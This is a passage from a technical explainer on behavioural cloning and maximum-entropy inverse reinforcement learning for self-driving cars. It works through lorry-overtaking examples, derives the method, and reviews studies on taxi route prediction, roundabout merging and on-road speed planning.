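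Codevilla and colleagues found this behaviour in their clones and called it the inertia problem. As the training data grew, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed stopped. To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. This raised success in the empty new town from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

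They also trained the same network twelve times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They report that the success rate in traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained to recognise photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% in the empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

Two clones trained on the same demonstrations drove differently because of their random seeds. One used more throttle and rear-ended other cars more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no threat. A passenger might call the first aggressive and the second nervous. Anyone comparing a clone's style with a person's therefore needs to train the clone several times with different seeds.

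### What the driver noticed and the car cannot

In causal confusion, the clone misuses information it has. An imitation gap arises when the demonstrator and the car perceive different things, as in Grislain and colleagues' maze and fog examples. Even with unlimited data, a clone can learn only how often the driver took each action, given what the car perceives.

Suppose a driver slows before a junction on one approach in twenty because she hears a siren. A car without microphones records the same inputs on all twenty approaches. A clone that predicts a distribution will slow down at random 5% of the time, mostly when there is no siren, and will usually fail to slow down when there is one. A clone trained with squared error will slow down very slightly every time. DAgger doesn't solve this if the person labelling the correct actions can still hear the siren, because her labels depend on it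 too.

Grislain and colleagues built IGDrivSim to measure how such gaps affect driving. They took recorded human driving from Waymo's dataset and restricted what the learning car could perceive by limiting its view to a small circle or cone, making its information about its own position less accurate, or hiding other vehicles at random. They removed slow driving and scenes without interaction, which left 152,808 training scenes, about 31% of the original set. They tested on 44,097 others.

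They then trained a second set of policies that combined cloning with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions and receiving a reward. The reward was −1 for each time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and −1 for each one in which it was off the road. It did not account for comfort, progress or style. In training, the reward had a weight of 0.05 and cloning had a weight of 1. The table shows the percentage of test scenes with at least one collision or departure from the road.

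| What the car could perceive | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalties | Off the road, cloning alone | Off the road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Own position blurred | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| A circle of 6 m radius | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| A circle of 4 m radius | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
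| A cone reaching 4 m ahead | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

The penalties helped almost everywhere, though some of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The largest gain was with the 4-metre circle, where departures from the road fell by 40%. Collisions stayed above 20% in every condition, perhaps partly because the policy controlled only one car. If the other cars kept to their recorded tracks, they could not brake for it as real drivers would.

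Grislain and colleagues conclude that an imitation gap explains much of cloning's failure, but their results only partly support this. Collisions rose as the view narrowed, as the explanation predicts, but the clone whose view was limited to a 6-metre circle left the road less often than the one that received the full recording. The penalties also helped when nothing was hidden. The researchers reply that even the full recording differs from human perception, since it leaves out sounds, for example. But the reinforcement learning stage may have helped partly by correcting compounding errors, because it trained the policy on its own trajectories rather than the driver's.

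The penalised policy also stayed closer to the human's path than plain cloning did in every condition except the cone, the tightest restriction, where it was further away. Cars trained with penalties braked hard when a road edge or another vehicle came into view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and braked smoothly.

### What engineers train on top of a clone

Cloning is still widely used. Foster and colleagues call learning from fixed recordings a dominant approach in practice, and Tesla told European regulators that its network learns by imitating good human driving. Grislain and colleagues reported in 2024 that a cloned model led Waymo's public contest for simulated road users. Faithful copying is the aim in that contest, as it is for any model used to predict drivers.

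Many researchers treat cloning as a starting point for the policy that controls the car. Kapse describes the common sequence, in which engineers first train the policy on human recordings and then refine it with reinforcement learning, rewarding progress and penalising collisions. The cloned policy can already stay on the road, so it needs less trial and error to learn to steer. Reinforcement learning then gives it practice in situations that its own actions lead to, and the collision penalty trains it to avoid crashes regardless of how often the demonstrator crashed.

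Adding the second stage isn't always better than improving the clone. Codevilla and colleagues compared their clone with an earlier one and with a combined system of this kind by Liang and colleagues. On an older CARLA test with a few other road users, in a new town with new weather, the earlier clone completed 42% of trips and the combined system 62%. Codevilla's clone, which had a deeper network and the speed estimate, completed 90% without any reinforcement learning. The systems differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of each stage, but a better network evidently helped a lot.

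*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examines about 100 papers that used CARLA and lists sparse rewards, safety guarantees, limited variety of behaviour and the transfer from simulation to real roads as persistent problems. The comparisons above all come from simulators, so the transfer problem also limits what they can establish about cars on the road.

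Adding a reward also changes whose driving the car copies. With Grislain and colleagues' penalties, an engineer decided that collisions are bad and how much avoiding them matters compared with resembling the driver. Few people would object to that, but a reward for progress is more contentious because its weight helps determine how long the car waits behind a lorry.

### Where the driver's intent goes

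Codevilla and colleagues had to give their clone a separate command, such as "take the next right", because a picture of a junction does not show whether the driver wants to turn left or right. The command supplies one kind of intent, namely where the driver is going. Without it, a clone at a junction would face the same problem as at the obstacle, with some demonstrations going left and others right.

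Cloning does not explicitly represent intent in the sense of what the driver prefers. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford course notes on robot autonomy, says that the method does not reason about outcomes or intentions. A large network may well partly encode a driver's preferences, because they help to predict what she does, but nothing in the training separates them from the other influences on her actions.

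Suppose the woman behind the lorry leaves 15-metre gaps because she dislikes waiting, drifts towards the lane marking out of habit, and once pulls out late because she misjudged another car's speed. The training data records each of these as an action in a situation, and the objective rewards the clone for predicting all of them. The late move counts for less only because it happened once. If she often misjudged speeds, the clone would learn to pull out late as thoroughly as it learns to leave 15-metre gaps.

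There is also no simple way to change only the 15-metre gaps in her clone's driving. An engineer could filter them out of the training data, record her again after asking her to leave more room, or add a penalty, but the engineer cannot tell from the clone whether she would have been willing to wait another eight seconds for a safer gap.

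## Fitting a driver's reward by maximum entropy

An engineer who wants to know how long a driver would wait for a safer gap needs the weights in the driver's reward, which recordings do not show. Maximum-entropy IRL estimates them by treating the driver's choices as partly random and finding the values that make the recorded driving most probable.

### Why optimal driving does not identify a reward

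Suppose a driver has come up behind slow lorries many times, always in the same traffic, and has done one of three things each time. Closeness is a score from 0 (no tight gap) to 3 (a very tight one).

| Manoeuvre | Delay (seconds) | Closeness | Share of occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Squeeze through | 0 | 3 | 10% |

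Early IRL methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's driving is the best possible. If this driver always does the best thing, her three manoeuvres must be equally good. With a weight a on each second of delay and b on each unit of closeness, that requires

6a = 3a + b = 3b

and the only solution is a = b = 0. The one reward that makes all her driving optimal is the reward under which nothing matters.

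If a driver overtook with a wide gap every time, we would have the opposite problem, because many different pairs of weights would explain her driving, as they did for the driver who pulled out ahead of a faster car.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) discuss both difficulties in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour clearly beats every alternative. The paper points out that this method has significant drawbacks when no such reward exists, which happens often because people drive imperfectly and the engineer's description of the road is incomplete.

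### Matching the driver's averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate a driver using averages of her features, without identifying her weights. Behind the lorry, her average delay is 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.2 seconds, and her average closeness is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. For longer drives, they add up each feature along the trajectory, counting later moments for less, and then average over trajectories.

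If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the driver's average reward is

4.2a + 0.7b

A car with the same two averages earns the same average reward, whatever a and b are. This is feature matching, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does it as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and work out its average features.
2. Find the weights, within a limit on their size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
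3. If that margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies, perhaps none of which matches the driver on its own. An engineer can inspect them and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 rounds in their driving simulator. Alternatively, the car can choose one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that make its averages match the driver's. In the lorry example, the car might stay behind every lorry on half its trips and squeeze past every lorry on a tenth of them, whereas the driver may have varied her behaviour from one lorry to the next.

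Many ways of driving can share the same averages. If delay were the only feature, a driver who stayed 70% of the time and squeezed through the other 30% would also average 4.2 seconds. So would one who stayed 40% of the time and otherwise overtook with a wide gap. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer either.

### Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed in 1957, to make the choice. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would build in a preference that the facts don't support.

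With delay as the only feature, the 70/0/30 split has an entropy of 0.61 and the 40/60/0 split has 0.67. The split with the highest entropy for an average delay of 4.2 seconds has shares of about 55%, 29% and 15%, and an entropy of 0.97. The other two splits each rule out a manoeuvre, which the average delay gives no evidence for doing.

To derive the general formula, write P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ and f(τ) for its feature totals. The aim is to maximise

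−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to two conditions: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average features Σ P(τ) f(τ) equal the driver's. The standard technique is to add each condition to this expression with an unknown multiplier, here λ for the total and a list w, with one number per feature, for the averages. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0

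Here w · f(τ) means each feature total times its multiplier, added up. Rearranging, P(τ) is exp(w · f(τ)) times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1. So

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(w · f) over every trajectory the driver could have taken.

This derivation does not assume a reward. It introduces the multipliers w to enforce the match, and they act as reward weights because trajectories with a higher w · f are more probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that this makes it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as a reward.

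They also describe a justification based on a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to what the driver will do, and an opponent picks the driver's true behaviour from everything consistent with her averages. The forecaster's penalty is the logarithmic one used to train clones. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst expected penalty. This supports it as a cautious prediction, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

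Under the formula, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore allows for a driver who sometimes chooses a trajectory with lower reward. Gleave and Toyer describe it as representing a person who pursues a reward plus a bonus for randomising, so that poor choices count as random mistakes.

### Fitting the weights behind the lorry

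To find w, a computer maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded trajectories. Its logarithm, averaged over the recordings, is

w · (observed average features) − log Z

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is simple because the derivative of log Z is the model's own average features:

gradient = observed average features − model's average features

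The computer raises a feature's weight when the driver's average for that feature is higher than the model's, and lowers it when the driver's average is lower. The fitting stops when the averages match for every feature, because the gradient is then zero. If the outcome of every action is certain, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the fitting could get stuck.

Fitting the lorry driver's reward starts with both weights at zero. The model then gives each manoeuvre a probability of one third, with an average delay of 3 seconds and an average closeness of 1.33. The driver's averages are 4.2 and 0.7, so the gradient is (1.2, −0.63).

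The first step therefore makes the weight on delay positive, as if she enjoyed waiting. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, this weight climbs to about 0.17 in the first five steps. It then turns round, because the increasingly negative weight on closeness accounts for more and more of her waiting. The fit ends at −0.313 per second of delay and −1.163 per unit of closeness, which gives these results:

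| Manoeuvre | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | −1.880 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Overtake with a wide gap | −2.103 | 0.122 | 40% |
| Squeeze through | −3.489 | 0.031 | 10% |

Z is the sum of the third column, 0.305. Dividing the two weights gives 1.163 / 0.313 = 3.7, so this driver's reward function penalises one unit of closeness as much as 3.7 seconds of delay. A behavioural clone of this driver would not provide this ratio.

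Two weights are enough to fit the shares of three options, so the model reproduces all three exactly. Real driving has far more possible trajectories than features, so the fitted model matches the average feature values but may not match how often the driver took any particular trajectory.

The overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both would leave the exchange rate at 3.7 seconds but change the probabilities to about 60%, 38% and 2%. Larger weights therefore describe a driver who follows her preferences more consistently. Some researchers represent this consistency with a separate rationality parameter that multiplies the reward, but her choices here determine only the product of that parameter and the weights.

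The exchange rate also depends on which features the engineer includes. If the engineer leaves out closeness, the same recordings give a weight of +0.213 per second of delay, so the driver appears to like sitting behind lorries.

With a small sample, the fit may also have no finite solution. If the driver happened never to squeeze through in ten recordings, the likelihood would keep rising as both weights fell towards minus infinity, because only infinite weights give squeezing a probability of zero. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the observed averages amounts to adding a penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty keeps the fitted weights finite.

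### Summing over every trajectory

Z is easy to compute for three manoeuvres, but for a minute of driving with one decision a second and five possible actions each time, it is a sum over about 10⁴² action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the sequences by working through the situations in two passes.

The backward pass computes a Z for every situation, which is the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. It starts at the end of the drive, where Z is 1 because nothing remains to happen. One step earlier, the computer multiplies exp(immediate reward) for each action by the Z of the situation that action leads to. The sum of these products is the Z of the earlier situation, and the computer repeats this until it reaches the start. The probability of an action is its product divided by the Z of the situation in which it is taken.

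The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 on the opening situation and uses the action probabilities to spread it over the situations that follow. Adding up each situation's probabilities over time gives its expected number of visits. Multiplying each situation's features by its expected visits and summing over all situations gives the model's feature averages, which go into the gradient.

Suppose the lorry driver first decides whether to overtake and then, if she does, which gap to take. The backward pass adds 0.122 and 0.031 to give overtaking a Z of 0.153, the same as staying, so she overtakes with a probability of 50%. If she overtakes, she takes the wide gap with a probability of 0.122 / 0.153, or 80%. The forward pass multiplies the probabilities of the successive choices to give 40% for the wide gap and 10% for squeezing through, which reproduces the average delay of 4.2 seconds.

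The computer runs both passes again after each change to the weights. The computation grows with the number of situations times the number of actions times the number of time steps, which is manageable for a road map but not for a finely described traffic scene with several cars.

### Whole trajectories or one action at a time

Earlier probabilistic methods applied the exponential formula to single actions, making the probability of each action in a given situation proportional to the exponential of the best total reward available after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues use a simple map to show that this gives different predictions from applying the formula to whole routes.

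Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch of road, and route 3 is separate from the start. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives 50% to each of the two roads out of A, because they are equally good. The shared road's 50% is then split at the fork, so routes 1 and 2 get 25% each and route 3 gets 50%. This model gives the routes different probabilities on the return trip, although the routes are the same.

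Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence. In action-by-action models, routes through places with many branches lose probability at every fork, so the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable. Behind the lorry, the fitted weights give probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% when applied to whole trajectories. If the driver chooses action by action, first whether to overtake and then which gap to take, the same weights give about 56%, 36% and 9%. The whole-trajectory model predicted better in Ziebart and colleagues' test on Pittsburgh taxi routes.

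One weakness of the maximum-entropy model is that its predictions depend on what counts as a separate trajectory. Suppose an engineer's description of the road splits "stay behind the lorry" into two versions with identical features, one slightly left of the lane's centre and one slightly right. The driver still stays behind the lorry on half of all occasions, so each version gets 25%. Refitting the weights gives −0.775 per second and −1.856 per unit of closeness. One unit of closeness now counts as much as 2.4 seconds instead of 3.7, even though the driver's behaviour hasn't changed.

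For the same reason, a probability of one third for each of the three routes is not obviously right. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most drivers would probably see the trip as a choice between two roads. Probabilities of 25% each for routes 1 and 2 and 50% for route 3 would then describe their choices better.

### When the outcome is uncertain

So far, each action has had a certain outcome. On a road it doesn't, because the result of pulling out depends on whether the driver behind eases off. To handle chance, Ziebart and colleagues imagined settling every uncertain outcome in advance, so that the formula applied as before, and then averaging over all the ways chance might have settled things. An exact average is generally too expensive to compute. They assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same however chance turns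 out, which gave

P(τ) ≈ exp(w · f(τ)) / Z × (probability of each outcome along the way)

This approximation makes the modelled driver too willing to take risks. In another invented example, waiting behind the lorry has a reward of −2. If the driver pulls out, the car behind has a 90% chance of easing off, for a reward of 0. Otherwise she has to brake hard, for a reward of −40. Pulling out has an average reward of −4, so waiting is better.

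The approximate formula gives pulling out a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(−40), or almost exactly 0.9, and waiting a weight of exp(−2) = 0.135. It therefore predicts that she will pull out 87% of the time. The bad outcome adds almost nothing to the weight for pulling out, so making it a thousand times worse would hardly change the prediction.

An engineer who fits a reward this way will misread a careful driver. If the driver pulls out only 12% of the time, a dislike of hard braking can't explain it, however strong. With the reward for a clean overtake held at 0, the engineer would have to set the reward for waiting at +1.9, and would mistake the driver's caution for a preference for staying behind lorries.

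Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the method by changing which uncertainty it maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory comes from both the driver's choices and chance. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, an effect the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Causal entropy includes only the uncertainty in each action, given what the driver has seen so far. It is called "causal" because later events cannot influence what she does now.

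Maximising causal entropy while matching the features gives a new backward pass. In the simplest case, without discounting, it uses two quantities:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + the average of V over the situations that may follow

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

Here φ(s, a) stands for the features of taking action a in situation s. The driver takes that action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Researchers call this method soft value iteration because replacing the log of the sum of exponentials with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard way to compute the best policy. The forward pass and the gradient work as before.

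For the uncertain overtake, the corrected method averages the rewards before taking the exponential. Pulling out then has a weight of exp(−4) = 0.018, compared with 0.135 for waiting, and its predicted probability drops from 87% to 12%. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal method and the 2008 method are identical when every action has a certain outcome. The correction therefore doesn't change the results for the three manoeuvres.

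The 2010 paper compared the two treatments of chance on simulated chases between three agents on a four-by-four grid, where moves could fail at random. After training on five chases in each of six settings, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better. The agents were computer programs, but a driver in traffic faces the same sort of uncertainty.

Economists had reached much the same equations from a different starting point. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, causal-entropy IRL is nearly equivalent to a standard family of economic models of choices made over time. In those models, choices look random because they depend on influences that the person knows about and the researcher doesn't. On that reading, the lorry driver may squeeze through on 10% of occasions because she is late for a ferry rather than by mistake.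 The fitted weights are the same either way, though a designer would want a car to copy the deliberate choice and not the mistake.

### What matching the features promises

When the fitting ends, the model's average features equal the driver's. A car that drives according to the model therefore earns the same average reward as the driver under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. This holds even if the true weights are unknown and the fitted weights are wrong. Abbeel and Ng say that their own feature-matching algorithm may not recover the true reward.

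Matching guarantees only that the car performs as well as the driver. Suppose her true weights are −1 per second of delay and −5 per unit of closeness. Her average reward is then −4.2 − 3.5 = −7.7, and so is the matched car's. Always staying behind the lorry would earn a higher reward, −6, but the matched car squeezes through 10% of the time because she did.

A car could instead always take the manoeuvre with the highest fitted reward. Here it would stay behind the lorry every time, since the reward for doing so, −1.880, is the highest of the three. Its averages would be 6 and 0 instead of 4.2 and 0.7, and the promise would no longer apply. If the driver's true weights were −1 and −1, her average reward would be −4.9 when driving herself and −6 in this car.

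The 2010 paper describes a case in which optimising is safe. The true costs in this case are quadratic, meaning that they depend on squares and products of quantities such as distance from a target. If the fit matches the averages of those squares and products, the best controller for the fitted costs does at least as well as the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues tested this with a simulated hovering helicopter. They made five poor demonstrations by adding noise to a good controller, and the controller learned from these hovered better than the demonstrations. A lane change in traffic doesn't obviously have quadratic costs, because collisions are all-or-nothing.

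Equal performance also depends on having the right features. If the driver leaves extra room for cyclists and no feature measures distance to a cyclist, a car can match all her feature averages and still pass cyclists too closely. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the true reward that the features miss in any one situation. This limit is reassuring when the missing part is small, but the missing part is large when a cyclist could be injured.

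Averages can also hide differences in risk. A driver whose closeness is always 0.7 has about the same average as one who scores 3 on 23% of occasions and 0 otherwise, but the second is probably more dangerous. An engineer can reduce this problem by adding a feature that counts very tight gaps, which the fit will then match too.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) address the same limitation more generally. They treat the reward as random and compare the demonstrator's and learner's full distributions of total reward, not only the averages. Roughly, they look for a reward under which the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to score below any given total. They tested the method on synthetic problems, animal behaviour and simulated robots, not cars.

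Finally, the guarantee holds for the driver's true averages, which an engineer can only estimate from a sample. Abbeel and Ng calculate how many recorded trajectories are enough to guarantee a given accuracy with their algorithm. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives about 77,000 trajectories for a 95% chance that the learned policy's total reward falls short of the driver's by no more than 5% of the largest possible total. In their simulator, they used a single two-minute drive per style, and the learned policies matched the demonstrations reasonably well but not exactly. For the "Nasty" style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy, so the policy hit other cars slightly more often.

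### Neural-network rewards and recent variants

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. A driver might not mind a small gap at walking pace but hate it at 110 km/h, and a sum of separate terms for gap and speed can't capture this unless the engineer adds a feature that combines them. A neural network can learn such combinations by computing the reward directly from the situation. The same likelihood still applies, and its gradient compares the demonstrator with the model in much the same way, but is taken with respect to the network's parameters instead of the weights.

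Gleave and Toyer point out that a non-linear reward removes the method's original justification, because there is no longer a fixed list of features to match, though the method still appears to work well in practice. The equal-performance guarantee depended on the same list, so it is lost too. The engineer can no longer use the simple exchange rate of 3.7 seconds per unit of closeness, since the network's trade-off may change from one situation to the next.

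Computing Z exactly is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Guided Cost Learning, a method from 2016, estimates Z from a sample of trajectories, weighting each one to correct for how likely it was to be sampled. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits this method with extending maximum-entropy IRL to large continuous problems.

Researchers are still changing parts of the method. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a reward based on distances and keeps the maximum-entropy fit. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies causal entropy to large populations in which each agent responds to the crowd as a whole.

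In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) add hard limits to the reward. Their model gives a trajectory a probability of zero if it enters a forbidden situation, and it infers which situations are forbidden by looking at where the demonstrators never go. On a six-by-six grid with patches of water that nobody could cross, it correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that none of the 20 demonstrations visited. If an engineer used this method on motorway recordings, it could mark the hard shoulder as forbidden even in an emergency, because no recorded driver had needed it.

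## Using the fitted reward to predict and to drive

An engineer can use a fitted reward to predict what a driver will do or to choose what a car does. "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced the method, tested it by predicting the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) and 3,000 hours. Software matched the GPS points to a road map and split the records at long stops into about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or too full of loops. A taxi looking for a fare may well drive in loops, so the remaining trips were probably more purposeful than the drivers' usual driving. The researchers fitted the reward to a fifth of these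 trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

In this model, each situation is one of over 300,000 road segments, and each action is a move from one segment to the next. The 22 features of a route are its miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of times it goes straight or makes each kind of turn. The researchers saved computation by comparing each recorded route with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

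For each test trip, they gave the models the start and destination and compared the predicted route with the one the taxi took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action (better of two versions) | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

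Speed alone accounts for most of what the drivers did, and the fitted preferences add about six percentage points of distance. Maximum entropy leads the action-by-action model by only one or two points, but it made a typical recorded route about 2.9 times as probable as that model did.

The researchers call the result the taxi drivers' "collective utility function". It is one reward for 25 people, so it may not describe any of them well. They suggest personalising route recommendations by observing a single user, but did not test this. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learning-based models of route choice, including those using IRL, still do not try to recover the costs that a driver perceives on each road.

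*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later fitted rewards to a road network with about 200 million situations. It reports that the fitted rewards predicted the exact route of 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times and hand-set penalties. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them were presumably following its suggestions, which would raise the score of whichever model had made those suggestions.

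Google's results also weaken the case for modelling whole routes. In a smaller set of cities, maximum entropy and an action-by-action method both predicted about 45.2% of car trips exactly when the reward was a weighted sum of features. Both reached about 50% with a more flexible reward that included a neural network, so the form of the reward made much more difference than the choice between the two methods.

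### Inferring a destination from part of a route

The Pittsburgh model can also infer intent in the sense of where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi has driven from A to B and might be heading for any of several destinations. For a destination D, Bayes' rule gives

P(D | route so far) ∝ P(D) × Z(B→D) / Z(A→D)

where P(D) is the probability of D before the trip starts, and Z(B→D) is the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from B to D. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The reward for the stretch already driven drops out because it is the same for every destination.

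In an invented example, 80% of fares from A go to the station and 20% to the airport. Time is the only feature, with a weight of −0.5 per minute. From A, the station is 10 minutes away by the direct route and 17 minutes via B. The airport is 20 minutes away via B and 22 minutes by another road. After five minutes the taxi reaches B, which leaves 12 minutes to the station or 15 to the airport. The ratios are

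station: exp(−6) / (exp(−5) + exp(−8.5)) = 0.36

airport: exp(−7.5) / (exp(−10) + exp(−11)) = 8.9

Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.29 for the station and 0.2 × 8.9 = 1.78 for the airport. The probability that the taxi is going to the airport rises from 20% to 86%, because passing through B is a seven-minute detour on the way to the station but the quickest way to the airport.

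The strength of this evidence depends on how consistently drivers follow their preferences. With a weight of −0.1 per minute, drivers often take slow routes, and the same detour raises the airport's probability only to 29%. The inference also assumes that this driver shares the fitted preferences. If she likes the river road through B and takes it to the station, the model will wrongly predict that she is going to the airport.

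Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on trips to five places around Pittsburgh, using the training trips to set the starting probability of each destination. In their example, a taxi heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of the three eastern destinations. The route did little to distinguish the two western ones, so their probabilities depended mainly on how often taxis went to each. The researchers suggest that a car could use such predictions to warn of traffic ahead without asking where the driver is going, or to turn on the heating at home before she arrives.

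### From road segments to steering and speed

Steering and speed vary continuously, so an engineer has to estimate Z. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, estimate it from a sample of trajectories that a car could actually drive:

1. Find paths through the scene that avoid collisions, allowing for the movement of other vehicles.
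2. Smooth them into paths that a car can follow.
3. Give each path a range of speeds close to the fastest that the car's physical limits allow. Where another vehicle is involved, do this separately for yielding and for going first.
4. Divide the range of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin holds about the same number of trajectories.

Z is then roughly the sum of exp(reward) over the sample, and the fitting works as before. The fourth step handles near-duplicates, such as the two versions of "stay behind the lorry". Without resampling, a manoeuvre would seem more probable just because the program had generated many variants of it. The result now depends instead on the bins, which an engineer still has to choose.

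The researchers used recordings of American roundabouts from the public INTERACTION dataset. They fitted one reward to 80 drives through a roundabout without interaction and another to 150 encounters in which a car merged in front of or behind another. They compared their method with three others that also use maximum entropy but estimate Z differently. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual paths on test recordings.

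| How the method estimates Z | Driving alone | Merging | Merging at a new site | Time to fit, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | 0.21 m | 0.07 m | 0.07 m | 5 minutes |
| Approximation around each recorded trajectory | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 90 minutes |
| The single best trajectory | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 21 hours |
| Guided Cost Learning, with neural networks | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | 30 minutes |

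The sampling method was fast because it generated its trajectories only once. Changing the weights changes the trajectories' rewards but not their features, so the method could reuse the same sample throughout the fit.

These results are historical and do not settle how neural-network rewards compare with weighted sums, because the researchers suggest that the training sets were too small for the neural method. The sampled trajectories also shared each recording's start and goal. If the test predictions did too, that would help explain errors of only 7 centimetres.

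Every sampled path avoids collisions, so a reward can fit the demonstrations without penalising crashes. The fitted reward ranks safe trajectories but may be a poor guide to unsafe ones. If an engineer used it to score unfiltered trajectories, a dangerous one could rank highly.

Later researchers often replace the sample with a short list of candidate plans from a planning program. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, generated 10 to 30 candidates per scene by combining ten target speeds with up to three lanes. They trained the scorer only on the paths of the cars that made the recordings, because those paths contained no aggressive or unsafe driving. The human's plan was among the scorer's top three in 69.88% of 2,246 test scenes, compared with 68.61% for a neural network that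 scored the same candidates. Some errors remained even when the scorer was given the other vehicles' exact future paths, partly because the list was too coarse to include everything a person might do. The researchers did not run a closed-loop test.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) also fits weights over a planner's candidates, but doesn't let the weight on any cost become negative. This assumes that nobody enjoys the things the engineer has listed as costs. Under that rule, the lorry model that left out closeness would have had its weight on delay stop at zero, rather than take a value implying that the driver liked delay.

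### A fitted reward on public roads

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a fitted reward in self-driving cars in Las Vegas. They work for Motional, which develops such cars. Their system controls only a car's speed along its lane, which includes following other vehicles, stopping at lights and reacting when someone cuts in.

A search program tries sequences of speeding up and slowing down over the next eight seconds and keeps up to 100 promising ones. A neural-network reward, trained by maximum-entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then scores them. The car follows the highest-scoring one until the next planning cycle.

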